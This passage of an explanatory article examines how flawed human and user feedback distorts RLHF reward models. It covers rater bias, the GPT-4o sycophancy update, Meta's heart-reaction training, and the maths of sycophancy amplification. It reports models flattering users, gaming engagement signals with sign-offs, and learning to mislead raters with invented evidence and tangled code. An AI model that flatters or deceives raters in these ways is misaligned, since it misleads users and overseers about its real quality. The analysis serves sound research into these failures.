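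That difference helps explain why removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper's opening summary reports 13 points as the effect of removing them, but the results section reports it as the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If both halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

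It is also unclear which group is right. Annotators who rate nearly everything at 95 can rarely contradict themselves by 15 points, so strict raters may look more consistent than they are. This could partly explain the negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating. The researchers leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Consistency checks also miss some systematic errors. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person will give consistent answers to a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

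### Do strained raters shift the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could bias raters. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Vendors often give many raters the same schedules and material, so this bias could affect many of them at once.

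In one of their examples, raters under strain produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. If raters would otherwise choose the two answers equally often, the validating answer's share rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward gap rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. This is small compared with the 0.8 in the Canberra example, but it would give validating answers an advantage on every prompt of that kind, and policy training could then make them more common.

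Such a shift would be hard to detect. Estimating a share near 50% to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,100 independent labels, but raters who work under the same conditions are not fully independent. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. At that rate, it would take more than 22,000 labels to match 1,100 independent ones.

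The share of strained raters, the 15-point effect and the correlation are all illustrative values, not drawn from real preference data. The paper measures neither raters' state nor any change in their choices. Its evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that direct evidence about people who compare answers is limited. The paper also proposes a pilot study of emotional style in three versions of one open model, but acknowledges that the study could not show whether raters' state had caused any difference. A company may, for instance, have made its model warm on purpose. A direct test would follow individual raters' choices as their exposure to distressing material builds up, but only the companies and their vendors have that data.

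### How an error reaches answers nobody rated

A bias learned on one subject can affect another because the reward model scores new answers by their resemblance to rated ones. Suppose its scores depend only on whether an answer is correct and whether it has headings, and it learned a bonus of 0.8 for headings from questions about capitals. It will also apply that bonus to answers about medicine doses, even though no one has rated any. If a correct answer without headings should score 0.5 more than a wrong one with headings, it will instead score 0.3 less, as in the Canberra case.

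When the correct answer is the one with headings, the same bonus widens the gap from 0.5 to 1.3 and does no visible harm, so the error can stay hidden. If the better answer has headings in 80% of test pairs where only one answer has them, a reward model that rewards only headings will reach 80% accuracy on those pairs and be wrong on the other 20%, where the plain answer is better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the rewritten answers described above, most of them to questions from other sources, to test four reward models trained on the Skywork data. The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, their rankings contradicted the majority of the human judges more than half the time. The vagueness test used questions about research on language technology, where broad statements are of little use.

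The models favored lists 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the raters, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerated the raters' preference. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference perfectly would give lists a bonus of 0.64 points. If two answers differed in nothing else, it would rank the one with a list higher every time, even though about a third of raters would have chosen the other. Best-of-N selection would then turn the raters' moderate preference into an almost invariable one.

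Across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' rankings and −0.12 with the human judges' choices. Turning a preference into a ranking can make it more extreme but can't reverse its direction, so some of the models' preference for these features must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the training labels, since the people who made them were not the people who judged the rewritten pairs. Jargon may have won in the training data because it tended to appear in better answers.

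### Can a strong model outgrow flawed labels?

A model does not always copy the mistakes in its training labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported that strong pretrained models fine-tuned on labels from weaker models often outperformed those weaker models. They called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

One explanation is that a strong model has already learned a good deal about the task, and the labels mainly affect which of its abilities it uses. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, no general rule predicts them, so the model does best on new examples by learning the correct rule and assigning an 80% probability to each label following it. The average loss is then about 0.50.

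Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer whenever it alone has headings, and make no other errors. The rule "prefer the correct answer, unless only the wrong one has headings" then fits every label, and its loss can approach zero. Training therefore pushes the student to reproduce the errors. A stronger model may find this rule sooner.

The evidence on reward models fits this account. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, when all eight reward models rejected a human label, the annotators usually agreed with the models. Evidently, reward models trained on imperfect labels can still detect many isolated mistakes. But the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers and jargon, which are regular features that a network can easily detect.

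*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier studies generally assumed clean data, although both the weaker teacher and the examples it labels often have systematic biases. The paper analyses mathematically how these biases affect the teacher's and the student's errors when some groups of examples are rare, and it proposes a remedy for cases where the student fails to improve on its teacher. In preference data, the rare group might be pairs in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one looks impressive, for instance because it has headings. With few such pairs, the training data gives a student little basis for distinguishing correctness from headings.

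A strong model is therefore most likely to outperform its labels when it can already identify the right answer, the errors follow no pattern it can detect, and the data includes many cases where the better response looks worse on the surface. It is likely to copy the errors when they follow a simple cue.

Human raters may be a harder case than weak models, because language models learn from so much human writing that they may be particularly good at predicting what people find convincing. A reward model built on a network that has learned Australia's capital can still give the Sydney answer the higher score, because it is trained to predict the rater's choice.

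## What happens when user votes are used as a reward?

Unlike a paid annotator, a chat user who votes on an answer often asked because they didn't know it, and any flattery in the reply is aimed at them. User votes are therefore likely to share a bias towards pleasing answers, which more votes won't average out. But users also have a real purpose for asking, which an annotator working through a queue of prompts lacks. OpenAI and Meta have both trained chat models on users' reactions and described what happened.

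### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' votes and new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

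OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account doesn't include the reward weights or a comparison with a model trained without the votes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

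The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their votes, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. But a model trained to win votes should do well on a test that counts votes even if its answers haven't improved, so the A/B tests were a poor check on the use of votes as a reward.

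Expert testers also chatted with the model before launch. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Press reports describe a clearer warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had judged the update too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. In the investigation itself, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. Engineers had made many versions and tested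 a handful on users.

That procedure resembles best-of-N selection, except that it chooses between whole models instead of answers. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test implicitly optimises models for keeping users. A company could therefore remove votes from its training reward and still end up with a more agreeable model, because it picks the version users like best.

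By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. It also said that OpenAI looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The withdrawn update had reportedly done well on the daily measure.

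### How a second signal can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how adding a reward can weaken an existing one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1.0 lower than a plain answer on the main signal and 0.8 higher on the user signal. If w is the weight on the user signal, the difference in total reward is

−1.0 + 0.8w

The last column of the table shows how training would change the starting model's odds of giving the flattering answer rather than the plain one. It uses the earlier formula for the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty, with β = 1.

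| Weight on the user signal | Total for the flattering answer, relative to the plain one | Its odds are multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | +0.2 | 1.22 |

The main signal penalises flattery by 1.0 points in every row. At a weight of 0.5, training still makes flattery rarer, but the odds of a flattering answer are about 1.5 times what they would be with the main signal alone. At weights above 1.25, training makes flattery more common than it was before training.

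The effect of a weight also depends on the spread of the scores it multiplies. If the user signal's scores were twice as far apart, a weight of 0.75 would have the same effect as 1.5 does here.

The same arithmetic suggests how changes that look harmless separately could cause harm together. Suppose the total starts at −1 and three changes each shift it by 0.4 in favour of flattery. Any one of them brings the total to −0.6, so training still discourages flattery, but all three bring it to +0.2, so training rewards it. The changes in the GPT-4o update may not have added up this simply, and OpenAI has not said that this is what happened.

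### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the numbers missing from OpenAI's account. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers collected 1 million answers, oversampling those with hearts to make up 10% of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the probability of a heart from an answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

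Without oversampling, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Oversampling raises the share of answers with a heart from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. In an ideal fit, this adds the same amount to every answer's log-odds and doesn't change how the answers rank.

Training a classifier also requires negative examples, but users had no negative counterpart to the heart. The researchers therefore labelled every answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A zero might mean that the user disliked the answer, or that they found it useful and moved on. The labels accurately record who pressed the heart, but most of the zeros are weak evidence of quality, so the model learns what makes people send hearts.

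This is also why valid refusals scored badly. People who ask for dangerous instructions seldom send a heart when the model rightly declines. Suppose ordinary answers get a heart once in 1,000 times and refusals once in 10,000. The reward model will then learn that refusals are a tenth as likely to get a heart, although nobody has voted against them. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but it helped only marginally. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

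The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters against three reward models, one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for hearts. The first two had learned from annotators' preference pairs, and their weights were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the Llama model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best one. They then gave each version to real users for at least a million prompts.

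| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative change, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. The 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

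Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward scores have no fixed zero, so the reward gap is easier to interpret than a percentage. At the higher weight, the gap is 0.25 points, which means that an annotator would prefer the baseline model's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% at the lower weight. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, so it is less clear how closely they depend on the hearts.

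### Affectionate sign-offs

The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their answers hardly changed. They also picked up phrases such as "bye, sending love!". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The label was attached to the goodbye, even though the user may have been pleased with everything that came before it.

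At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which also ended conversations.

The sign-offs probably explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" kept getting twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone is the most likely source of the rest. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Banning the word "bye" would remove the most obvious symptom but leave most of the change in behaviour.

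Users also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing between true and false answers, so a cheerful answer that named Sydney as Australia's capital might well have scored higher than a plain one that named Canberra. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Four biases in thumbs-up models

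Nie and colleagues also tried to learn from users' reactions to Meta's AI characters. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, vote up, vote down or write a comment. The rankings of chat models from the continuation and thumbs-up models largely matched those from the team's main reward model.

The team still judged user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It describes four biases, though without measuring them:

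- **Delayed feedback.** Users seldom vote on a clarifying question, but they do vote on the concrete answer that follows it. The thumbs-up model therefore learns to prefer long answers to questions, even when the policy needs to ask one.
- **Ending bias.** Thumbs-up votes cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common. The researchers connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it matches the goodbyes in the heart experiment.
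- **Uneven vote ratios.** The balance of positive and negative labels varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict votes partly by recognising the use, without assessing the answer.
- **Confounding context.** The models give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

A reward model can look good just because some kinds of request get a higher share of upvotes than others. Suppose that half of all votes come from role-play, where 90% are positive, and half from image generation, where 60% are. Suppose also that a model scores every role-play answer above every image answer and gives all answers of the same kind the same score, so it can't separate good role-play answers from bad ones. With ties broken at random, it will still rank a randomly chosen upvoted answer above a randomly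 chosen downvoted one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The heart model's test result has a similar weakness. The model ranked an answer with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time, but the answers came from different conversations, so some of that success may reflect which conversations attract hearts. In a preference pair, both answers follow the same conversation, so the topic and the user's mood can't explain the rater's choice.

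Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn without pairs. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness data, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels ranked pairs about 3% less accurately than one trained in the standard way, and the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for one-sided feedback, but every label in the experiment came from a rater who had compared two answers. In a chat product, users decide which answers to vote on, and that choice causes several of the biases above.

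Nie and colleagues kept annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward because they could control the quality and mix of that data. After their twelfth version failed, they used predictions of thumbs-up votes and continued conversations only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers when choosing fine-tuning data. A flawed score used this way can only favour some of the answers that the models have already written, so the policy isn't repeatedly rewarded for finding new text that exploits the flaw.

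That limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. The heart experiment also trained on the best of a few candidates, and repeating this for thousands of steps was enough to produce the sign-offs. The number of rounds and the weight given to the user signal matter as much as the choice of method.

### Do people rate the more useful assistant higher?

Votes are a less safe reward because people don't always give better ratings to assistants that help them more. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. The Microsoft Research team asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. It asked who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then helped them break the task into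 parts.

The people who had to plan wrote better briefs but rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a higher mental load. An LLM judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, after the researchers removed formatting so that headings wouldn't affect the scores. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, but people who rated a sample of the briefs also favoured the planning group's briefs, by a wider margin.

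The lower ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. Planning raised the average time for the first brief from about 16 minutes to 28, and some users might reasonably decline to spend 12 more minutes on a slightly better brief. However, nobody used both versions on the same brief, so participants could feel the extra effort but couldn't see how much it had improved their brief. The planning group also wrote better second briefs, when neither group had the planning tool, and a rating given after the first brief couldn't reflect that later benefit.

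The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings. If a developer did, the reward would favour the version that required less of the user, unless another signal measured the quality of the work.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied agreement instead of effort. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. System prompts instructed one to put accuracy first, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no such instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

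Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions, and 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. In a separate study of email writing, the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

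These ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy on a benchmark, not in the rated conversations. Their prompts also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to how the accurate version disagreed with them.

The two agreeable versions also scored no higher than the version without instructions, which already sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions. Used as a reward, these ratings would have penalised the accurate version but given no extra reward for extreme flattery. This makes it hard to attribute the GPT-4o episode to votes alone. But people in the study rated an assistant after short discussions of set topics, while ChatGPT users vote on single answers to their own questions.

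### Why developers still want user votes

Annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, and Han and colleagues argue that these guidelines may not match what ordinary users care about. Votes also cover the tasks that people actually use the product for. Even after the rollback, OpenAI considers votes often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The best evidence in favour of user votes is that a model of past reactions can predict future ones. Han and colleagues used such a model to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of their chat model that had not been trained on hearts. The average scores correlated at r = 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried the versions. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. Meta could therefore estimate how users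 would react to a new model before releasing it.

New users who gave hearts to a larger share of the answers they received on their first day were also more likely to still be active in the second week, with 8% higher odds for every ten percentage points. Thumbs-up votes had a slightly weaker association with returning, and thumbs-down votes had a negative one. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like the chatbot may both send more hearts and return more often, so the result doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

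After the rollback, OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would address the problem of rewarding goodbyes and other momentary pleasures. This may be difficult to do. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's answers than heart reactions are.

The correlation of 0.95 also comes from models that had not trained on the heart score. Once the policy trained on it, the predictions were too high. The average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The heart model still ranked the versions correctly, but its scores did not show that they had become less helpful. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart model to screen new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

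## Does the next model learn to avoid the bad output?

A low score from the reward model makes a bad output rarer in the next model only if:

- the policy writes that output during training, so that the reward model can score it
- the reward model scores it below the other answers to the same prompt
- no other reward signal outweighs the difference
- the output does not return through the data used in later training

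The last two conditions are easy to overlook, because both can fail while the reward model is working perfectly.

### How much rarer does a low score make it?

The policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty has a simple formula:

π(answer) = π_start(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only r/β matters here, so a score of −3 with β = 1 has the same effect as a score of −0.3 with β = 0.1. We call r/β the scaled score.

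Suppose the starting model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 2% of its answers, and all its other answers have a scaled score of 0. If the Sydney answer has a scaled score of −3, its new probability is

0.02 · e^(−3) / (0.02 · e^(−3) + 0.98) = 0.0010

| Scaled score of the Sydney answer | Probability after training | Sydney answers per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| −1.5 (noise has halved the penalty) | 0.45% | 4,500 |
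| 0 | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| +1 (a mistaken bonus) | 5.3% | 53,000 |

Random label flips can halve a reward gap. In this example, the halved gap leaves more than four times as many wrong answers as the full penalty would, though training still removes most of the wrong answers. A mistaken bonus only a third the size of the full penalty makes the wrong answer more common than it was before training.

No finite penalty brings the probability to zero. Getting from 2% to one in a million takes a scaled penalty of about 10.

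The effect also accumulates if each new model starts from the previous one and trains on similar scores. A scaled bonus of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 each round, so the Sydney answer would rise from 2% to 5%, 13%, 29% and 53% over four rounds. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this if engineers measure drift from the latest model. In Meta's work on AI characters, Nie and colleagues measured it from a moving average that included intermediate versions of the policy, so the reference point also moved during training.

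A model can also learn to avoid one bad answer by giving another. Suppose a weaker model, asked for Australia's capital, answers Sydney 60% of the time, Melbourne 30% and Canberra 10%, and users have complained only about Sydney. A scaled penalty of 3 on that answer cuts it to 7%, but Melbourne rises to 70% and Canberra only to 23%, so the model is still wrong more than three quarters of the time.

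If the Sydney answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each draft and always scores highest, best-of-16 selection will return it 28% of the time, however small its lead in score. If it always scores lowest, the system will practically never return it, because all sixteen drafts would have to give that answer.

This analysis describes an ideal end point. Real training usually stops before reaching it, and adjusting the network to change the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

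### Answers that never come up in training

The formula reweights every possible answer, but reinforcement learning directly adjusts only the answers that the policy writes during training. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous dose when asked about a medicine, and training includes 100,000 answers to such questions. There is about a 90% chance that the dangerous answer never appears. If it doesn't, no update can use the very low score that the reward model might have given it. If the finished product then answers 100 million such questions with the same error rate, about 100 people will get the dangerous dose.

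The probability of a dangerous answer that is never sampled can still change indirectly, though nothing in training measures whether it rises or falls. It will probably fall if the policy learns to avoid similar answers, but it may rise if the policy learns to sound more decisive.

DPO, by contrast, trains on the answers in its preference pairs whether or not the policy would generate them. A complaint about a very rare answer may therefore have more effect as a DPO pair than as another label for a reward model that will never score such an answer again.

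Faults that are not especially rare can also go uncorrected. Many training methods compare a few answers to the same prompt and reward those that score above the group's average. With four answers per prompt and a fault in 2% of answers, 92% of groups contain no faulty answer. If nearly every answer has the fault, most groups contain no answer without it for comparison.

The choice of training prompts therefore matters a good deal. Nie and colleagues trained two chat models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. In a live test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on recent prompts, and 1.6% more regularly. The team also looked for prompts on which the reward model's scores varied widely between answers. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores had worked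 badly, because long conversations got low scores regardless of difficulty, and role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented fourfold.

Meta's characters sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. To reduce this, the team used answer length to find prompts that triggered the repetition, added a penalty for long answers in reinforcement learning, and changed how the DPO loss treated the marker that ends a reply. The rate of endless loops in live traffic fell by 57.8%. The team made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the result shows that a developer can make a bad output much rarer when it is easy to detect and provoke.

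### When does training make a model more sycophantic?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the same policy formula to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for any prompt,

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

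The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if the answers that agree have larger weights e^(r/β), on average, than those that don't. The same result can be written as

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the answers that agree and those that don't. If the starting model almost never agrees with a certain false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a reward model that favours agreement has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues point out that this protects models that are confident of the facts whatever the user says.

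The condition depends on average weights, not average scores, and a few very high scores can dominate the weights. In an invented example, all corrective answers score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and 10% score +3. The agreeing answers average −0.6, so the reward model seems to discourage agreement. With β = 4, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, training does make agreement rarer, since m₁ is 0.91 and m₀ is 1. With β = 1, m₁ rises to 2.3 and training makes agreement more common. A developer who checked only the average reward gap, or only a lightly trained policy, would wrongly expect agreement to become rarer with β = 1 too.

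Shapira and colleagues also trace the problem to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a corrective one can create a gap between the two kinds of answer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds in those comparisons favour it. Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons without meeting that condition. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

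The paper conjectures, but does not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. This is usually the case with votes in a chat product.

Researchers measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and this happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions.

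That is a lot of prompts on which the reward points the wrong way, but the reward models still favoured correction on most of them. A count of prompts doesn't show the overall effect of training, which depends on the size of the gaps and how often the starting model agrees. The model also wrote these answers under instructions to take one side, and the agreement a policy produces on its own may be subtler.

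The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N increased, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less common on the others. Some of this change was inevitable because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, but a gap measured on one model's made-to-order answers also predicted the direction of change for a different model. A version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, although PPO training changes many other things too.

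Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward. On prompts where the user is wrong, it subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

In the Sydney example, a scaled bonus of 1 gives m₁/m₀ = e, so the penalty is exactly β, which cancels the bonus and lowers the probability from 5.3% back to 2%. The paper proves that the corrected reward produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does. The correction stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had.

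The team has not trained a model with this correction. It cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who made best-of-N selection less sycophantic by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To use the correction, a developer would need a detector that recognises both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it, including implicit agreement. The detector would make errors, and a policy trained to score well could learn to exploit them.

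### Did RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

If the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, training can't make the wrong ones rarer, but it may make them more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once against a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and once against a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule was meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of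 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. The raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved the outputs, and how often they approved wrong ones on questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

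| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that often passed all the raters' own tests but failed others. When the reward was true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones much less often.

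The study was widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the ICLR Blogposts site. In the reading task, neither reward model received the story, so neither could check an argument against it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the critics' reruns, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

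The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't explain all of the original result.

Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to simulate raters who have no time to check it. The critics say the original paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward model couldn't see them.

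The human results still stand as measurements. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. They retrained models in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has tested how much this mattered.

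The critique points to a different likely cause. A scorer without access to the story gives a correct answer and an equally persuasive wrong one the same reward on average, so training can only improve persuasiveness. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when the scorer can't check the facts, but weak evidence that RLHF produces misleading models when the scorer can check them.

### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

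An output can become more common even if the reward model can't detect it. Nie and colleagues wanted Meta's characters to use fewer emojis, so they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

The researchers blame the conversation history. A language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns, and the training prompts were real conversations that contained emojis. They conclude that developers have to clean the prompts as well as the reward model.

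This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Emojis may accompany something that the reward model can detect, such as a cheerful tone. Suppose half of the answers are cheerful, and 30% of those contain an emoji, compared with 10% of the others. If cheerful answers have a scaled score 1 point higher, training raises their share from 50% to 73%. The share of answers with an emoji then rises from 20% to 25%, although the emojis themselves add nothing to the score. A second run that also removed emojis from the conversation history would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

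The team's work on repeated phrases gives some support for cleaning the prompts. Its characters overused expressions such as "OMG", which appeared in 4.14% of responses, and "mind blown", which appeared in 3.2%. The team used a program to remove or reduce such phrases in both the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning prompts, which cut their use in live traffic by 60%. Since the team cleaned both at once, the result doesn't show how much cleaning the prompts contributed.

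### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI had rewarded this habit by accident, and later models kept it after the company withdrew the feature responsible.

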